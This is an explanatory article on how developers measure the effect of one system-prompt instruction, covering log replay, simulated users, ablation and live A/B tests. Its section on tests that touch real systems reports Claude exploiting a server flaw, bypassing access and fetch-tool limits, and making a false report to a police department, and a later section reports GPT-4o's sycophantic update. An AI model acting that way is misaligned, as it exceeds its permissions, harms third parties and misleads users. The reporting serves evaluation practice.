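In the simplest replay, which OpenAI used on its ChatGPT conversations, the model writes the next reply in a logged conversation. The shop's developers could cut each conversation just before the old assistant changed an order and check whether the new version asks for confirmation first. This takes little work, and the customer's messages are all real.

However, it tests only one reply, which the earlier replies in the log can influence. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark that tests tool use this way, warns that a history of correct replies can serve as examples and artificially raise the score. The shop's logs would contain changes that the old assistant made without confirmation. The model might copy this behavior, which would make the new instruction look less effective than it is.

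A fuller replay sends the customer's logged messages one at a time and has the model write every reply. But the customer was responding to the old assistant, so the logged messages may not fit the new replies. For example, the next logged message may be "Thanks, bye" when the model has just asked, "Shall I send it to your work address?"

*Tokengeist* (2026) shows how often a replay can differ from its log. The model chose the wording and the details of tool calls, but each turn had to be the same type as in the log, either a tool call or a message to the user. For 16.4–20.2% of the assistant's turns, the researchers had to add a one-line instruction to get the right type. The same fix would ruin the shop's test, because it would tell the assistant to change the address at the point where the new instruction tells it to ask.

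Tools raise a similar problem. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mock replay from live replay. Mock replay gives a new model or prompt the tool results from the log, while live replay reruns the original plan on live systems. Mock replay is repeatable and makes no calls to outside systems, but the log has no result for a tool call that the old agent never made. Live replay can return different results because the systems may have changed since the log was recorded. For example, a parcel that was in transit may have arrived.

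*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much a borrowed history matters. Its benchmark has 490 scenarios in which a user's requirements build up or change. In one, a beginner's stock-tracking spreadsheet gradually grows to include barcode scanning, live updates across several locations and demand forecasting. The user then asks for a schedule to build it all in a couple of months, and the model should point out that this is no longer realistic. A simulated user reveals the facts in stages and reacts to the model's replies.

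Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the second model part of the first one's conversation. They did the same with scenarios that the first model had failed and the second had passed. The table shows how often the second model's result changed to match the first's.

| What the second model received | Fail became pass (%) | Pass became fail (%) |
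|---|---|---|
| The user's messages from the first model's conversation | 45.8 | 54.2 |
| The whole conversation up to the last reply | 62.5 | 60.4 |

When a model received its own earlier conversation instead, its result changed in only 3.6% of cases with the user's messages alone and never with the whole conversation. This comparison probably somewhat overstates the effect of the borrowed history, because a new conversation with the same model would also change some results by chance, and the control leaves out most of that variation.

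A developer who compared only average scores might miss the problem and conclude that replay was good enough. On 200 matched cases, the pass rate was 36.5% with the reacting user, 35.0% with replayed user messages and 32.5% when the model wrote only the last reply.

Replaying logs from an old prompt will probably make a new prompt's results more like the old prompt's. Replay is still useful for comparing the next reply with and without an instruction, but it is a poor way to find out how a whole conversation would have gone. To keep the history fair when people compare two models in a live conversation, *CharacterFlywheel* describes choosing at random which model's reply continues the conversation, regardless of which one the person preferred.

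### Simulating the user

A simulated user is a second language model given a goal and some facts, such as an order number and a reason for a return. It chats with the assistant until the task is finished, and a program then checks the result. Unlike a logged conversation, a simulated user can respond when the assistant asks something new, though it may give answers that a customer wouldn't.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks, all with the same assistant. The table compares the people with GPT-4o, one of the simulated users.

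| Share of the user's messages (%) | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

Simulated users also tended to give more details at once and complain less than people did. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Asking a simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. In a small trial, one such prompt made some of the simulator's habits more human but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

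This could distort the instruction's measured effect as well as the shop's overall score. Confirmation prevents errors when a customer has been vague or the assistant has misunderstood. If the simulated customer states every detail clearly in the first message, there will be few errors to prevent, and the instruction will seem to add only an extra question.

The choice of simulator matters too. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same assistant on 115 retail tasks with four simulator models, and its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. People then attempted 18 of the tasks. With participants in the United States, the assistant succeeded in 39.0% of attempts at tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, and in 30.8% of attempts at tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs. Part of the second difference is to be expected, because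 a success rate of zero cannot fall.

Testing with a single simulated customer can also hide differences between groups of real customers. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

Training a simulator on real conversations can make it much more convincing. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 88,000 support chats from a telecommunications company, averaging 20 turns each. In blind comparisons, 16 of the company's employees could hardly tell the best model's conversations from real ones. They rated conversations from GPT-4o mini, which had only a prompt, as the least realistic. A trained classifier still separated the best model's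 conversations from real ones 97.7% of the time, so there were differences that people didn't notice.

Other recent simulators also pass as human fairly often. In a small blind test, annotators judged 72% of the transcripts from *PersonaForge* (2026) to be human, compared with 75% of real ones. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports 80.4% for its simulated users, nearly twice the rate for the default ones. However, a simulator that sounds human can still make tasks too easy.

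A developer choosing between two prompts needs the simulator to rank them correctly, even if both scores are too high. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did. That study covered only mathematics tutoring and document writing, and it compared whole assistants, which usually differ by more than the effect of adding one sentence to a prompt.

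Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each domain. The shop could run all 500 cases with simulated customers and have staff from outside the project play the customer in 50 of them. If the instruction helps with simulated customers but not with staff, the developers should suspect the simulator, although 50 conversations are enough to detect only a large discrepancy.

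### Grading what the product needs

The tasks in the study by Zhou and colleagues came with an automatic check that compares the final database with an expected result. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. One reason for the disagreement is that the check can't distinguish a failed task from a correct refusal of something the shop's policy forbids.

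Customers can also misjudge success, since someone who gets a refund against policy will probably be pleased with it. The shop therefore needs both a program to check whether each order change was correct and the customer had agreed to it, and people to rate whether the conversation solved the problem.

A language model can grade more conversations than people can, but developers should first compare its grades with people's. In tests by Veyret and colleagues, GPT-4o mini rated the customers it had simulated as more coherent than real customers (4.98 compared with 4.52). A model that grades this way would give higher marks to any prompt that makes an assistant write more like the model.

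### Privacy, cost and access

Customer conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes payment details, so the shop needs permission to use them in tests and should replace whatever identifies a person. Realistic substitutes are better than labels such as "[NAME]", which could reveal that the conversation is a test. The substitutes also have to match across the conversations and the test database. If a conversation mentions order 4471 but the database lists the order under another number, the assistant will fail for a reason that no real customer would encounter. Training a simulator on the logs doesn't remove the privacy problem, because a model can repeat details from its training data.

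Realistic tests also cost more than short ones. Suppose each of the 500 conversations takes ten calls to the model, with 12,000 input tokens per call. Running them with and without the instruction uses 120 million input tokens, or $600 at $5 per million, before paying for output, simulated customers and human graders. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) treats randomised experiments on real users as the deciding evidence for a launch, but each one uses up traffic and takes several days.

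Outsiders have a harder time because they have neither the logs nor the complete prompt. They can test the finished product through its website, as Wang and colleagues did, but that is slow. The team limited itself to 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, a single account would need about six days to ask one system all the questions five times. The terms of service may also forbid automated use. Even with unlimited access, an outsider can't measure the effect of one of the company's instructions in the product, because they can't remove it.

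### Tests that touch real systems

The most realistic test would give the assistant the product's real tools and let it use them. That can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company describes four kinds of action that Claude took during tests and everyday work inside the company:

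- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

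More serious incidents have happened in security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a case where testers deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a case where a misconfiguration left it on. In that case, Claude's instructions wrongly described a simulation without internet access, so neither the model nor the testers could rely on them.

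The shop's assistant has less dangerous tools, but a careless test could still refund real money or email hundreds of customers. The developers should connect it to a copy of the order database, with a refund tool that only records the request and an email tool that saves messages to a file. Both tools should have the same names, descriptions, delays and error messages as the real ones, since the assistant's behaviour may depend on any of them. The test machine should have no passwords for the live systems and no internet access. Before the first run, someone should try to reach an outside address from that machine and confirm that it fails.

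## How to measure what one instruction does in a deployed prompt

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how one line in Claude Code's system prompt lowered the quality of its coding in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so before its release Anthropic added an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to at most 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Staff tested the line for several weeks, saw no drop in the evaluations they ran, and shipped it with the new model on April 16.

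Users were already complaining about Claude Code by then, mostly because of two unrelated changes. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort in March, and a bug was deleting the model's earlier reasoning from resumed sessions. While investigating, staff removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, this time using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic took the line out on April 20.

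### What the first tests missed

The first round of evaluations was too narrow. Anthropic doesn't say which evaluation revealed the drop, but it says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes the model smarter on hard problems, so a set of easier problems might not have shown it.

The line's effect also depended on its context. According to Anthropic, the line caused the problem "in combination with other prompt changes", so a test of the same line in an older version of the prompt could have missed it. Developers who used the models through the API were not affected.

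The evidence against the line is weaker than its quick removal suggests. Anthropic gives no margin of error and doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, and the more it ran, the more likely one score would drop by chance. The drop appeared on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though both models attempted the same tasks. Removing the line was still sensible because its only benefit was shorter output.

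An instruction can help one task and harm another in the same product. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added the same general rules to prompts for two small open models. With the rules, Qwen 2.5 passed 22 of 30 data extraction tests, up from 4, but only 9 of 30 tests on questions about supplied documents, down from 26. Llama 3 did slightly better on the document questions, passing 22, up from 19. The document tests checked only for citation marks and expected words, so the answers may not have become less accurate. But a developer who tested only data extraction would have adopted the rules without learning that Qwen passed fewer document tests.

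Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it still tests lines by removing them. Changes that might make the model less capable also get a waiting period and a gradual release. More Anthropic staff will use the public version of Claude Code instead of the one for testing new features. The Claude Code team told Willison that the system prompt has a designated owner who must approve every edit.

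### Adding a line and removing one

Developers can measure a line's effect by adding it to a prompt or by removing it from one (ablation). Both methods compare the prompt with and without the line, so they give the same result if the rest of the prompt is the same. In practice, the rest of the prompt changes between the two tests. If a developer tests a new line by adding it in March and tests it again by removing it in September, the September result is the one that measures the line's effect in the current prompt.

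Measuring the effect of one instruction requires keeping everything else fixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against changing the model, token budget, harness version or scoring procedure at the same time.

Deleting text also shortens the prompt, which can matter when the text is long. *VibeMemBench* (2026) describes a test of coding agents that received records of earlier sessions, some containing stray instructions that seemed to hurt performance. Across 62 cases with four attempts each, deleting the lines flagged as instructions added 0.60 successful attempts per case, while deleting the same number of other lines at random added 0.48. Without the random deletions, a tester would have blamed the instructions for a loss that came largely from the length of the records.

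*HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) uses two controls of this kind for a prompt with one paragraph of advice on the type of task and one of general advice. Four versions of the prompt contain both paragraphs, only the task advice, only the general advice, or neither. A fifth replaces the task advice with advice for a different type of task, and a sixth uses meaningless symbols to match the original's token count exactly. If the real advice works better than the symbols, length can't be the reason. If it also works better than the mismatched advice, the benefit depends on what it says about this type of task. For a 20-word line in a 20,000-token prompt, length hardly matters, so deleting the line is enough of a test.

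### Two lines that do the same job

Removing one line at a time can give a badly misleading picture when lines duplicate each other. Suppose the online shop's assistant has the rule about confirming order changes in two places, the system prompt and the description of the tool that makes the change. These are invented results for all four versions:

| Rule in system prompt | Rule in tool description | Order changes made correctly (%) |
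|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 97 |
| No | Yes | 97 |
| Yes | No | 97 |
| No | No | 91 |

Removing either copy alone has no effect because the other one still works. A developer who tests each removal separately, sees no loss and deletes both lines will raise the rate of wrong changes from 3% to 9%. Adding the lines one at a time is also misleading, because whichever copy is added first appears to produce the entire six-point improvement.

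The interaction between the two lines is the score with both, minus the score with each line alone, plus the score with neither. Here that is 97 − 97 − 97 + 91 = −6 points. An interaction of zero would mean that each line has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered what looks like this problem with PaperQA2, an agent that answers questions from scientific papers. They switched off each of its 18 parts in turn and ran 50 questions once with each part off. For fifteen of the parts, removing that part alone did no detectable harm. They then removed those fifteen cumulatively, three at a time, and ran 38 new questions three times at each stage.

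| Parts removed | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61.4 |
| 3 | 56.1 |
| 6 | 50.9 |
| 9 | 43.0 |
| 12 | 52.6 |
| 15 | 0.0 |

Gao and colleagues don't explain the fall to zero, but a likely cause is that two parts of PaperQA2 did the same job and the agent had lost both by the last stage. One was the tool that gathers evidence from papers, which was among the last three parts removed. The other was a fallback that gathers evidence automatically if the agent has none when it writes its answer. In a run that they inspected, the fallback made up for the missing tool. Most of PaperQA2's parts are tools and software settings, but written instructions can back each other up in the same way.

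Developers can guard against this by grouping the lines that govern the same behaviour, wherever they appear, and removing the whole group first. If the score doesn't drop, they don't need to test the lines separately. If it does, they can put the lines back one at a time to find the smallest set that restores the score.

### Varying several lines at once

A factorial design tests every combination of lines, so two lines require four versions of the prompt, as in the shop example, and three require eight. Each line appears in half the versions, so every run helps measure every line. The design also measures interactions between lines, which one-at-a-time tests miss.

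A line's average effect over all the versions can differ from its effect in the prompt the company uses. In the shop example, the system-prompt rule adds 6 points when the tool description lacks the rule and 0 when the description includes it, as it does in the current prompt. The average is 3 points, so developers should look at the separate comparisons as well.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) used a full factorial design to vary output format (free form, JSON or XML), persona (none, generic or expert) and urgency (none, moderate or emergency). It tested the resulting 27 prompts on five OpenAI models with 164 programming problems.

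The number of versions doubles with each extra line, so 20 lines would need more than a million. A fractional factorial design tests only a balanced selection of the versions. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) describes one that tests five changes to how a model is built and trained, using 16 of the 32 possible combinations. The drawback of testing fewer combinations is aliasing, which means that certain effects can't be separated from each other.

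Aliasing could mislead the shop's developers. Suppose they add a third line, about tone, that has no effect on order changes. They test only four of the eight possible versions: three with one line each and one with all three lines. The version with only the tone line scores 91, and the other three score 97. The two versions with the tone line average 94 and the two without it average 97, so the line seems to lower the score by 3 points. The whole difference actually comes from the interaction between the two copies of the confirmation rule.

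Other designs suit prompts with many parts. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) includes the same number of components in every prompt and chooses the combinations so that each component, and each pair, appears about equally often. This avoids long prompts that contain every available technique, but it measures each component alongside only a few others. A developer with a long deployed prompt could instead remove the same small number of lines from each version. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) divides a prompt into slots, runs every combination of the possible texts for those slots, and uses regression to estimate what each text contributes.

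### How many test items

The most efficient test runs both versions of the prompt on the same items. Most items will have the same outcome either way. Let d be the share whose outcome changes in either direction, and let δ be the effect to detect, which is the share that improve minus the share that get worse. Each item then counts as +1, 0 or −1. The average of these values is δ and their variance is d − δ², so with n items the standard error is √((d − δ²)/n). The number of items needed is

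n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the line has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ. If 15% of outcomes change and the developer wants to detect a 3-point effect, n is about 1,300.

| Items needed to detect an effect of | 5% of outcomes change | 15% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 150 | 460 | 930 |
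| 3 points | 430 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 11,800 | 23,500 |

Many teams have only a couple of hundred test cases. With 200 items and d = 0.15, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so a true 3-point loss would be statistically significant only about one time in five. A test this small can reliably detect only effects of about 7.5 points or more. If Anthropic's first evaluations were that size, they could easily have missed a 3-point drop even on the right kind of task.

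A small trial run can be used to estimate d. In one comparison by Jadhav and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had to answer 164 problems in JSON, first with no other additions to the prompt and then with the expert persona and moderate urgency as well. With the additions, it failed 18 problems it had previously solved and solved 8 it had previously failed. The result changed on 26 of the 164 problems, so d was 0.16. The net loss was 6 percentage points, which wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.076).

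Testing the two versions on separate items would be much less efficient. At a success rate of about 75%, detecting a 3-point effect would take nearly 3,300 items per version.

Effects on current models may be smaller than 3 points. *ReasonLab* (2026) compares eight prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions. On four open-weight configurations with built-in reasoning, no technique differed from a direct question by more than 0.51 points. Detecting a half-point effect with d = 0.15 would take about 47,000 items. Few developers need a test that large, because an effect that small rarely matters much.

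### Repeated runs and related items

Some outcomes change between two runs of the same prompt, even at a temperature of 0. Gao and colleagues tested a customer-service agent with 48 removable parts. In one run of 40 retail tasks, the agent succeeded on 67.5% with all its parts and 85.0% with none. Averaged over three runs, the figures were 75.0% and 75.8%, so most of the 17.5-point gain from removing the parts in the single run was noise.

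Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces the noise from variation between runs, but not the error from having a limited sample of items. New items reduce both, so repeats make the most sense when new items are scarce or expensive, or when the developer cares about reliability itself.

Before comparing two prompts, developers should run the unchanged prompt several times to see how much its score varies. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank tests its support chatbot on simulated customers. Nubank estimates this variation from six runs of a fixed configuration. Six runs measure it only roughly, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.5 times the measured one. The difference between two single runs also has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of one run.

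The formula for n assumes that the items are independent. But a line is likely to have similar effects on ten conversations with the same customer, or on ten questions from one template. Commey's 30 document tests, for example, were 15 handwritten ones plus 15 variations produced from templates. With m items per group and a correlation of ρ between their effects within a group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten conversations per customer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 1,300 conversations give only as much information as about 460 independent ones. An analysis should treat the customer or template as the unit, for instance by resampling whole groups to calculate the margin of error.

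### Testing many lines

If a developer tests 20 useless lines and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which for 20 lines raises the number of items needed from 1,300 to about 2,500. Screening all the lines on one set of items and then retesting the few that stand out on new items takes fewer runs. The retest also corrects the estimated effects, which the screen tends to exaggerate because lines stand out partly by luck.

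The comparison prompt needs to be chosen as carefully as the threshold. When Gao and colleagues removed each of the customer-service agent's 48 parts in turn, 13 removals seemed to do significant harm, while chance alone would produce only two or three. But they compared each removal with the median result for each task across all 48 removals, not with the complete agent. If most versions of the agent solved a task, its median counted as a full success. This raised the comparison average to about 85%, while a typical removal scored about 79%, so almost every part looked useful. Yet the agent did just as well on new tasks with all 48 parts removed.

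*Signal or Noise?* (2026) describes removing the rules, prohibitions or example code from instruction files for web development, but only when the whole file had an effect. This saves money, but it skips files in which a helpful line and a harmful one cancel out, and a developer could improve those files most easily.

### Showing that a cut does no harm

When developers shorten a prompt, they usually want to show that nothing got worse. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show this, because a small enough test will almost never find one. For example, Gao and colleagues removed all 44 parts from an airline agent's prompt and described the drop in its score from 83.3% to 78.3% as modest. They had only 20 tasks, so the drop is equivalent to one task, and the true change could be a large loss or a gain.

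A non-inferiority test is designed for claims that cutting an instruction causes "no loss". The developer first chooses a margin, the largest loss they would accept in return for the shorter prompt. The cut passes only if the 95% confidence interval for its effect excludes losses that large or larger. With a margin of 3 points, an estimated change of −0.5 would pass if its interval ran from −2.2 to +1.2 but fail if it ran from −5.9 to +4.9, although the change is not significantly different from zero in either case.

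If the cut has no effect, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing is about (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/margin². With d = 0.15, that is about 1,300 items for a 3-point margin and 11,800 for a 1-point margin. At the same d, a result of no net change on 200 items rules out only losses of more than about 5.4 points. Anthropic's claim of "no measurable loss" from its July 2026 cut would be much more informative with a margin and an interval.

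Before testing a prompt with some lines removed, the developer should decide how much worse the assistant may get at each thing those lines were meant to do. If the developer sets these margins after seeing the results, any disappointing result can become acceptable. Each function needs its own margin because the overall success rate can hold steady while the assistant starts issuing refunds without permission. A rule against unauthorized refunds should have a far tighter margin, and its test items should be likely to make the assistant break it.

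### Moving to live use

Offline tests use old or simulated conversations, so the next step is to try the change on current traffic. In a shadow run, the system sends a copy of each live request to the new prompt and records the reply, but the customer sees only the old prompt's reply. This reveals new kinds of request, formatting errors, delays and costs without putting customers at risk, as long as the new version's tools can't change anything real. Like a replayed log, a shadow run can't show how customers would have reacted to the new replies.

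A staged release, or canary release, then gives the new version to a small share of customers. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a scheme in which the new version serves perhaps 10% of traffic. If its results hold up over a set period, it gets the remaining traffic too. If they get worse, the system automatically returns to the old version.

Early stages can catch only large problems. Suppose the shop's old prompt makes a wrong change in 3.1% of conversations, and the new prompt serves 1,000 conversations. If the new prompt is just as accurate, the shop would expect about 31 errors, give or take 5 or 6. An error rate a quarter higher would produce about 39, which could easily be due to chance.

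Measuring the line's effect requires a randomised experiment (an A/B test). The shop would randomly assign each customer to the old or new prompt, keep them on it, and compare the results. Without random assignment, the results might differ for other reasons, such as customers with the newest app getting the new prompt first.

Live tests need more data than paired offline tests because each conversation uses only one version. The shop had decided to adopt the confirmation rule if it prevented at least a quarter of wrong changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, from 3.1% to 2.3%, it would need about 6,900 conversations with each version, or more if many customers come back. It should set the length of the experiment in advance, because checking every day and stopping at the first significant result produces many false alarms. It can still stop early if serious harm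 passes a separate limit.

Nubank improved its support agents using human review and model judges, then tested them in live experiments. Gupta, Rossell and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that the card-delivery agent raised the bank's net promoter score for AI support by 37 points in large A/B tests. This score is the percentage of customers who would warmly recommend a service minus the percentage who are unhappy with it. The result supports the overall approach but doesn't show the effect of any one instruction, because the agent's development involved many changes.

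The company still has to monitor the results after release. At Anthropic, three changes affected different groups of users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Staff at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Saving version details with live conversations, as with test results, lets the company separate such changes later.

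A prompt's existing lines need to be tested again when the model changes, since their effects may have changed. After an edit to the prompt, at least the lines that deal with the same behaviour need retesting too. The Claude Code team told Willison that it runs its full set of evaluations on each new model before switching to it. Those evaluations compare the models' overall performance, so the team would still need removal tests to find out which lines are no longer necessary with the new model.

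### When offline and live results disagree

Offline scores are useful for a release decision only if changes that improve them also tend to improve live use. Schultzberg's Spotify paper, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), argues that a company has to check this across its past changes. A judge model can agree with people about individual replies and still fail to predict which changes will help customers.

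Schultzberg tried the check on 183 headline experiments from the media website Upworthy, each comparing two headlines for the same article. A judge model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the live outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After correction for measurement noise, differences in clarity explained only 2.3% of the variation in how clicks changed. This is an extreme case, because clarity and clicks are different goals and a vague headline can attract clicks. The experiments also didn't involve prompts. But many companies make a similar substitution when they score an assistant's replies for helpfulness, hoping to reduce repeat calls.

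Even a strong relationship between offline and live effects would leave most changes needing a live test. In one of Schultzberg's worked examples, offline effects explain 60% of the variation in live effects, and the company accepts a 10% risk of a wrong decision. The company could release 14% of changes and reject 6% on offline evidence alone, but it would have to test the other 80% live.

A judge model can even reverse the measured direction of an effect. In another example, a new version raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The judge marks 90% of the old version's good replies as good but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the style changed. The measured effect is then −0.25 points. More test items would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. People have to grade a sample of replies from both versions to detect it.

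A company that releases changes on offline evidence alone stops learning whether that evidence is reliable. Schultzberg proposes running live experiments on a random sample of those changes.

Live measurements can be wrong too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results. The problem became clear within days of the full release. OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm and started restoring the old model the next day.

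This was mainly a change in training, so it is weak evidence about the effect of any one instruction, but the same testing failure could happen with a prompt. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, and its A/B test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, which agreeable answers tend to attract. The offline and live results agreed, but neither revealed the problem. OpenAI also believes the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, much as Anthropic's length limit did harm only alongside other edits.

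*SAGE* (2026) describes a similar gap in a job-search service. A fault made the search results worse, and a measure of bad results rose by 40% in a week. The ratio of job dismissals to applications, which was the closest measure based on users' behaviour, barely changed. A team monitoring only clicks and applications would have missed the fault, so live tests should include direct checks of quality, with people or a well-tested judge model reading a sample of the conversations.

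### The same technique alone and in a full prompt

The most direct way to test whether a technique's benefit carries over from a short prompt to a full production prompt is to measure its effect in both, with the same model and test items. Published studies that do this are very hard to find. The closest ones add a technique to prompts that differ in a few other ways.

Jadhav and colleagues come nearest to measuring what one instruction does in a deployed prompt. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the programming problems with the plain prompt and 79.3% when it had to answer in JSON, a gain of 5.5 points. But averaged over all nine combinations of persona and urgency, JSON lowered its score by 2.7 points. The score fell in most of the other combinations, so a developer who tested the JSON instruction only with the plain prompt would have wrongly expected it to help there.

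Jadhav and colleagues also added up the separate effects to predict the score for each combination. For JSON with the expert persona and moderate urgency, the prediction was 85.4%, but GPT-4o-mini scored 73.2%. It fell short of the prediction in all eight combinations of three additions, by 7.6 points on average. GPT-4o fell short by 4.2 points on average, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version did slightly better than predicted. The newer models might be better at handling several instructions at once.

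Those shortfalls are less certain than they look. Each prediction adds three gains to the plain prompt's score, and each gain is measured from that same score. If the plain prompt happened to score 3 points too low, all eight predictions would be 6 points too high. Jadhav and colleagues ran each problem only once per prompt, so a plain-prompt score that was low by chance could explain a good part of GPT-4o-mini's average shortfall. It could also have exaggerated the 5.5-point gain from JSON alone. Even the fullest of these prompts was also far shorter than a typical product's prompt.

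*Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) compares how much techniques help in weak and strong prompts for recognising psychological themes, such as gratitude, in text. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the weakest prompt raised one model's score on one theme from 0.51 to 0.60, the largest gain from any technique added to that prompt. Adding it to a prompt that already had carefully chosen wording and examples slightly lowered scores on average. This fits the idea that techniques help less when a prompt is already good, but even the largest gain was not statistically significant.

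A proper comparison would need four versions: the short prompt and the full prompt, each with and without the technique. The difference between the technique's effects in the two prompts has about twice the variance of a single effect, so detecting a 3-point difference would take about 2,600 items, compared with 1,300 for a 3-point effect in one prompt. Running all four versions on each item would take about 10,400 runs, four times as many as for one effect, and half of them would use the long, expensive prompt.

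Outside researchers can rarely run such a study because they don't have a product's full prompt. The companies that make these products do, and Anthropic already measures what individual lines do inside Claude Code. Testing the same lines in a short prompt would take little extra work, but Anthropic hasn't published results from either kind of test.
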